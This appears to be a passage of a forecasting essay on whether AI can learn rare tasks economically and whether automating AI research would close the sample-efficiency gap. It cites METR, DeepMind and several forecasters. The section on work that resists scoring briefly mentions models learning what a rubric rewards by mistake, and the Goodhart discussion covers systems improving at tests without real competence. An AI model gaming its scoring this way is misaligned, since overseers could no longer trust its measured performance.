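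The answer also depends heavily on $V$. In this example, all million tasks together are worth only 14 billion dollars, whereas Patel puts the wages of the world's knowledge workers at tens of trillions a year. If a developer could earn 1 trillion dollars from the whole list, training would be profitable for about 69,000 tasks even at 1 million dollars each, and those tasks would account for 81 percent of the value. At 100,000 dollars each, the profitable tasks would account for 97 percent. So for tasks that developers can train on at all, premise 5 depends as much on the market as on learning, and it gets weaker as AI earns more.

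### Spreading the cost over every copy

A developer can justify spending far more than an employer to teach a task, because it can spread the expense over every use of the model. No employer would spend $1 million teaching one bookkeeper to reconcile accounts, but if a model will reconcile accounts 10 million times, the same training costs its developer 10 cents per use. In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train that person, who could work on only one project at a time, but a model can go through the repositories once and every copy then has the skill.

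Spreading the cost this way, known as amortisation, makes slow learning affordable for common tasks. Developers can also reuse environments for later models, which spreads the cost further. But the saving depends on how many customers need the task, and a rare task may have only one.

An office that pays its suppliers once a month does so 60 times in five years. If a bookkeeper would charge 200 dollars a month, training a model on the office's own rules saves money over that period only if it costs less than 12,000 dollars. Foody expects many companies to train their own versions of open models, at a fraction of what leading developers spend. That may make sense for a bank with thousands of similar cases a day. For the small office, putting a page of instructions in the model's input would be much cheaper when that is enough.

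### Better data or better architectures

Developers can also improve training data for many tasks at once. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, measured how much this had helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public text collection and one public model recipe, which includes the network's architecture and training method. They trained small models using combinations of these recipes and collections, then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

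At the largest scale tested, the 2025 text collection reached the same score as the 2019 one with a twelfth of the computation. The 2025 recipe reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent. Across all combinations of recipe and collection, adding one effect for the recipe and one for the collection accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

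Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on architectures mattered little. Much of it made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments on small models cannot measure. Careful selection of text may also help small models more than large ones, because small models have less room for useless material. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data, or from a few changes that matter mainly at large scale.

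The study only weakly supports the view that progress comes from buying expertise one task at a time. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same archive of web pages, and a better filter can improve the data on thousands of subjects at once. In November, Patel attributed the improvement to better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. But the experiment did not test synthetic data, and filtering cannot recover a procedure that nobody has put on the web.

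### Mechanize's prediction

Mechanize, the company that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded, predicted in June 2025 that reinforcement learning would soon have its "GPT-3 moment". GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in its input, often better than models fine-tuned for those tasks. Mechanize expected training across thousands of varied environments to give agents the same ability.

Barnett and colleagues estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about six years to do them without a break. Increasing the computation a thousandfold, to roughly what developers used for pretraining, would raise that to about 6,000 years, and Barnett and colleagues put the order of magnitude at 10,000 years.

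Writing so many practice tasks by hand would be impractical, so they proposed "replication training", in which the model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to build a copy that behaves identically. The copy is scored against the original program. This could teach persistence and careful reading, but they doubted that it would be enough to automate all work, because skill at software might not carry over to management or to planning in other fields.

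Some later evidence fits the prediction. A model trained on office tasks also got better at fixing software, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. Developers have bought far more varied environments, as Mechanize expected. But if a jump in generality had made task-specific training unnecessary, they should have started to buy less of it, and judging by Mercor's revenue, they appear to be buying more. Chetan Rane, who manages Scale AI's environment business, told Kantrowitz in February that training generalises to some extent but has "fundamental limitations". Rane also thought that models from different developers were diverging as each developer concentrated on different kinds of work.

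The training may not yet have reached the scale Mechanize had in mind. The billion dollars that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending would buy between 500,000 and 5 million practice tasks at 200 to 2,000 dollars each. Even if each task represented eight hours of human work, the total would be about 460 to 4,600 years. Developers don't publish their totals, so outsiders can't tell whether training has reached that scale.

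That makes the prediction hard to refute. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* mocks a similar 2025 argument that earlier training had used poor environments and that good ones would soon bring a large improvement. Someone can always say that the next set of environments will be the good one. So far, the evidence favours gradual gains in adaptability over a sudden jump.

### Work that resists scoring

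Developers cannot easily buy practice on tasks that nobody can score or repeat. In the interview with Grant Sanderson, Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check. A developer can easily check whether an online order has gone through, but Amazon would soon block a developer that ran a thousand attempts at the same checkout. With coding tasks, programmers can make hundreds of identical copies of a software project and give the model the same problem in each, so any difference in the results comes from what the model did.

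There are no such copies of a new business or a day's trading, because the world changes between attempts. Patel gave this as a reason for models' slow progress in using computers. Models have since improved a lot at that, and copied websites probably helped, so developers can overcome part of the problem by paying for simulations. But a market is much harder to simulate than a checkout, because the simulation has to reproduce how other people would react.

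Other work is easy to repeat but hard to score. Two programs may pass the same tests even though one is well designed and the other is hard to maintain. A specialist can write a rubric for good design, but over a long training run the model has many chances to learn what the rubric rewards by mistake.

Private knowledge that keeps changing adds a recurring cost. Patel notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the judgments a job requires can differ from day to day, even for the same person. In the break-even example, if training stays useful for one year instead of five, each task is worth a fifth as much. The limit falls from 1,000 tasks to 200, and coverage drops by 11 points.

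A reader of that essay replied that a large group of AI agents might manage the whole process itself by identifying which skills its members lacked, building the environments, and training on them. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a job sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. The reader conceded that this would not work for learning to win a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. An office that wants to know whether paying early will get it better terms has the same problem on a smaller scale.

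## Whether automating AI research would close the gap

Training an AI system on a rare task may never be worth the cost, but automating AI research could make other tasks cheaper to learn. If AI systems became good enough at AI research to invent a better way of learning, developers could use it to reduce the number of examples needed ($n$ in the long-tail argument's cost formula) for every task in the tail, including tasks they had never thought of.

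This is the route that Patel proposed in November 2026. The argument has three premises:

1. AI research has measures of success that a computer can check.
2. Current models excel at well-specified problems, as their results in mathematics show.
3. Learning methods that researchers develop on narrow measures turn out to work widely.

Therefore, systems that are good only at AI research could soon produce systems that are good at nearly everything.

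### What changed between June and November

In November, Patel still thought that current models learn poorly, as he had in June, but he had changed his mind about how long the missing ability would take to arrive. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. According to Reed, Patel also thought then that it would require deploying AI broadly across the economy. By November, Patel expected automated research inside the AI companies to come first.

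Progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his mind. By his account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high-school contest problems in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In the podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, recorded before he changed his view, Patel had asked whether AI could solve such a problem and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. This turned out to be possible, and he now thinks those jobs may not matter much to the forecast. If AI research is more like mathematics than like video editing, models could automate it while still being bad at most other work.

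Patel expects such systems to make as much progress in a single year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, so progress would have to be about six times as fast as its recent average.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

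The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of method gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4.

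METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

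Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the figures. The company interviewed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked an index of 92 tests. After 1 April 2026, the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human editing.

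The two reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. DeepMind's index was rising 30 percent faster than before, which is METR's lower figure for Anthropic. Half a year is a short time to distinguish a speed-up of that size from noise. The companies may also differ in how much they rely on AI. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement for his models' recent leap, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He said this in an interview and gave no new measurements to compare with the October report.

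Neither index can show whether models have become more sample-efficient. Benchmark scores rise when a developer finds a method that needs fewer examples, but also when the developer supplies more examples. Suppose coding agents let a team build 200 practice environments in the time it used to take to build 100. The team's models could then gain abilities twice as fast, even though each ability took as many examples as before. METR had access to Anthropic's records on data efficiency, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but METR's main published findings include no figure for data efficiency. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

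### Choosing what to measure

In a reply to Patel on X, Cindy Wu argued that optimising a measure is the easy part. Someone first has to use data and environments to turn a vague goal into a measure that a system cannot game, and Wu regards this as most of the work of building AGI.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. One, for pretraining, is the loss on text the model hasn't trained on, which any computer can calculate. Others, which don't depend on the training method, include how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how soon a model trained only on text written by 1700 could arrive at general relativity.

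Loss is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of performance on the long tail, because rare skills barely affect it. A research system rewarded for lower loss might therefore do just as well by slightly improving predictions of common text. Rewarding lower loss encourages sample efficiency only if researchers fix the amount of training data, as Kim and colleagues did.

The relativity test has a different problem, which is that every early attempt would presumably fail. The training text would contain none of the nineteenth-century work on electromagnetism and curved geometry that was essential to Einstein's theory. If every candidate scores zero, researchers cannot use the test to choose which one to develop further.

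So Wu's objection applies more strongly to some goals than to others. Sample efficiency is easier to measure than general competence, because once the tasks are chosen, it's straightforward to count examples. But the choice of tasks still matters a lot. If a developer selects learning methods by how fast they learn new video games, it may end up with one that learns games quickly but is only average at learning everything else.

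### Is AI research enough like mathematics?

Patel quotes Ord, who grants that AI is starting to automate mathematical proof but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of study. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and adds that they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a conjecture mostly for the understanding that comes from settling it, whereas an AI company will use a training method that works even if nobody understands why.

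One example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew that attention, its central component, could pass information across long sequences and allow training on many parts of a text at once. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have combined the existing ideas into a transformer two years earlier. A system that methodically tried combinations of known ideas might have done so.

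Perhaps it would have, but Douglas has the advantage of knowing which combination worked. There must have been a vast number of other combinations in 2015, and testing them takes much more computation than checking a proof. A computer can verify each step of a proof with certainty, but a researcher has to train models with a new learning method to find out whether it is better, and Epoch AI suspects that some important improvements matter mainly at large scale. Reed notes that other writers expect the supply of computation for experiments to limit automated research. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would hit such a limit within a year, but it is not confident about this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

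People still direct most of the research. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, but METR's interviewees described AI mostly as an assistant. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. At DeepMind, people choose the directions, design the experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong. Choosing a direction is close to what Ord says is missing in mathematics, so it may be the last part of the job that AI takes over.

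### Widely useful methods can still be hungry for data

Patel has good examples of methods that spread beyond their original uses. Researchers built the transformer to improve machine translation, but it also works well for predicting all kinds of text and generating images. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other kinds of work.

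Reinforcement learning produced only narrow game-playing agents until developers applied it to models that already had broad knowledge from pretraining.

A more serious problem for the argument is that a method can work in many fields and still need a huge number of examples in each. The transformer needed large collections of translated text to learn translation, and of images to learn image generation. Someone with only a dozen cases of the office's March currency problem needs a method that can learn from a dozen cases, and the transformer's success with both text and images is little evidence that such a method is near.

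Human researchers have rarely improved sample efficiency. Reed doubts that the industry has done much to raise it, since gains credited to algorithms often come from better data, and Patel's study with Han suggests the same about pretraining. Automated researchers learn from human researchers' papers, but would need to be good at something those researchers rarely managed. However, human researchers had little reason to try while text was plentiful, and the savings that Mandal and colleagues achieved on a small dataset suggest that others could have found gains if they had looked.

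### Problems that exist only in the world

Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* takes its name from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a datacentre to keep getting better at tests without becoming competent at much else.

Text usually describes a task without recording how anyone did it. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. No comparable record exists of people raising money from investors or choosing between drone designs for a war. Reed compares training a model on what people have written about such things to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

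Simulation might supply the missing examples, but Reed has two objections. The first is that a system that does not understand a task cannot tell whether its simulation is accurate. Reed points out that on SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept. The second, which Reed credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information does not exist until people act. For example, customers don't know what they will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

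One reply is that the automated researchers don't need to master any of these tasks in advance, only to build a system that learns quickly once it is released. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and leads the Alignment Research Center, takes roughly this view. In the interview that Mowshowitz summarises, he expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. Reed's argument would then show that such a system needs contact with the world, but not that it needs years of it. In the office, it could ask about the landlord's invoices on its first morning. Reed is still plainly right about questions that only time can answer, such as whether paying early brings better terms.

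Reed anticipates this reply too. To find a good method for learning on the job, researchers have to compare candidate methods on a varied set of real problems. A sealed datacentre may not provide the variety of real problems that evolution had.

This objection seems too strong for short tasks. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people did. People had designed those games, and a computer could run them thousands of times. The objection is stronger for long tasks. Suppose a developer wants a system that learns an employer's preferences over six months, as a new video editor does. The developer could test a thousand methods at once, but if each trial depends on a real employer's reactions, it can complete only two rounds a year. Simulated employers would react much faster, but a method that learns to please them might not please a real one.

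### How long the acceleration would last

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated AI research would keep accelerating itself for long enough to close the gap. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

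This intelligence explosion would run on a roughly fixed supply of computation and real-world data. Better AI would use that supply more efficiently to produce still better AI, and these efficiency gains would have to continue through many orders of magnitude before running out. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that they would.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Take the gap of 500-fold to 10,000-fold that may remain between people and models that learn from scratch. Closing it would take about 9 to 13 successive halvings of the number of examples. Suppose, purely for illustration, that automated researchers need a year for the first:

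| Time for each halving, compared with the one before | 9 halvings | 13 halvings |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 80% as long | 4.3 years | 4.7 years |
| Equally long | 9 years | 13 years |
| 20% longer | 21 years | 48 years |

Better AI researchers shorten each step, while harder discoveries and scarce computation lengthen it. METR's assessment does not show which effect is stronger, because it covers about one year of faster progress and does not test what would happen if the supply of computation stopped growing. The table's requirements may also be higher than necessary, since covering the long tail depends on how much data each *additional* task takes.

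Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest in that debate, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" afterwards. In his November lectures, Christiano also expects AI to start automating AI research, as it has started automating mathematics. He told Patel there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Christiano and Patel both cite METR's assessment among their reasons, so their forecasts are not separate evidence that research has accelerated.

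### Results that would show it working

A good test of sample efficiency is how quickly an AI learns a video game it has never seen. Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest shop for computer games. That alone wouldn't show that AI learns quickly, since a system might need a thousand hours of practice on each game. To measure learning speed, researchers could give a model and first-time human players the same number of hours on games released after the model's training ended, then compare how far they get. Full-length games would be a harder test than ARC-AGI-3 because a player has to remember things for days.

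A developer could test whether automated research caused the improvement by training two models of the same size on the same data, one with the best method people had found and one with a method AI had invented. If the second needed a tenth of the playing time, the developer could then try both on tasks that weren't used to develop the method, such as identifying macrophages on one laboratory's slides or learning an office's payment rules from corrections. If the second also needed a tenth of the examples or corrections there, that would be direct evidence for Patel's third premise. If the improvement appeared only in games, Wu's objection would look much stronger.

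A cheaper test is to train models on only as much text as a child encounters. An AI-invented method that let these models learn reliably from examples in their input would directly narrow the gap with people, regardless of its effect on benchmark scores.

Another sign could be the number of expert demonstrations and practice tasks that a developer has to buy for each new skill. Total spending is a poor guide, because a company whose models learned faster might buy training for many more skills. Developers presumably know the number per skill, but none publishes it.
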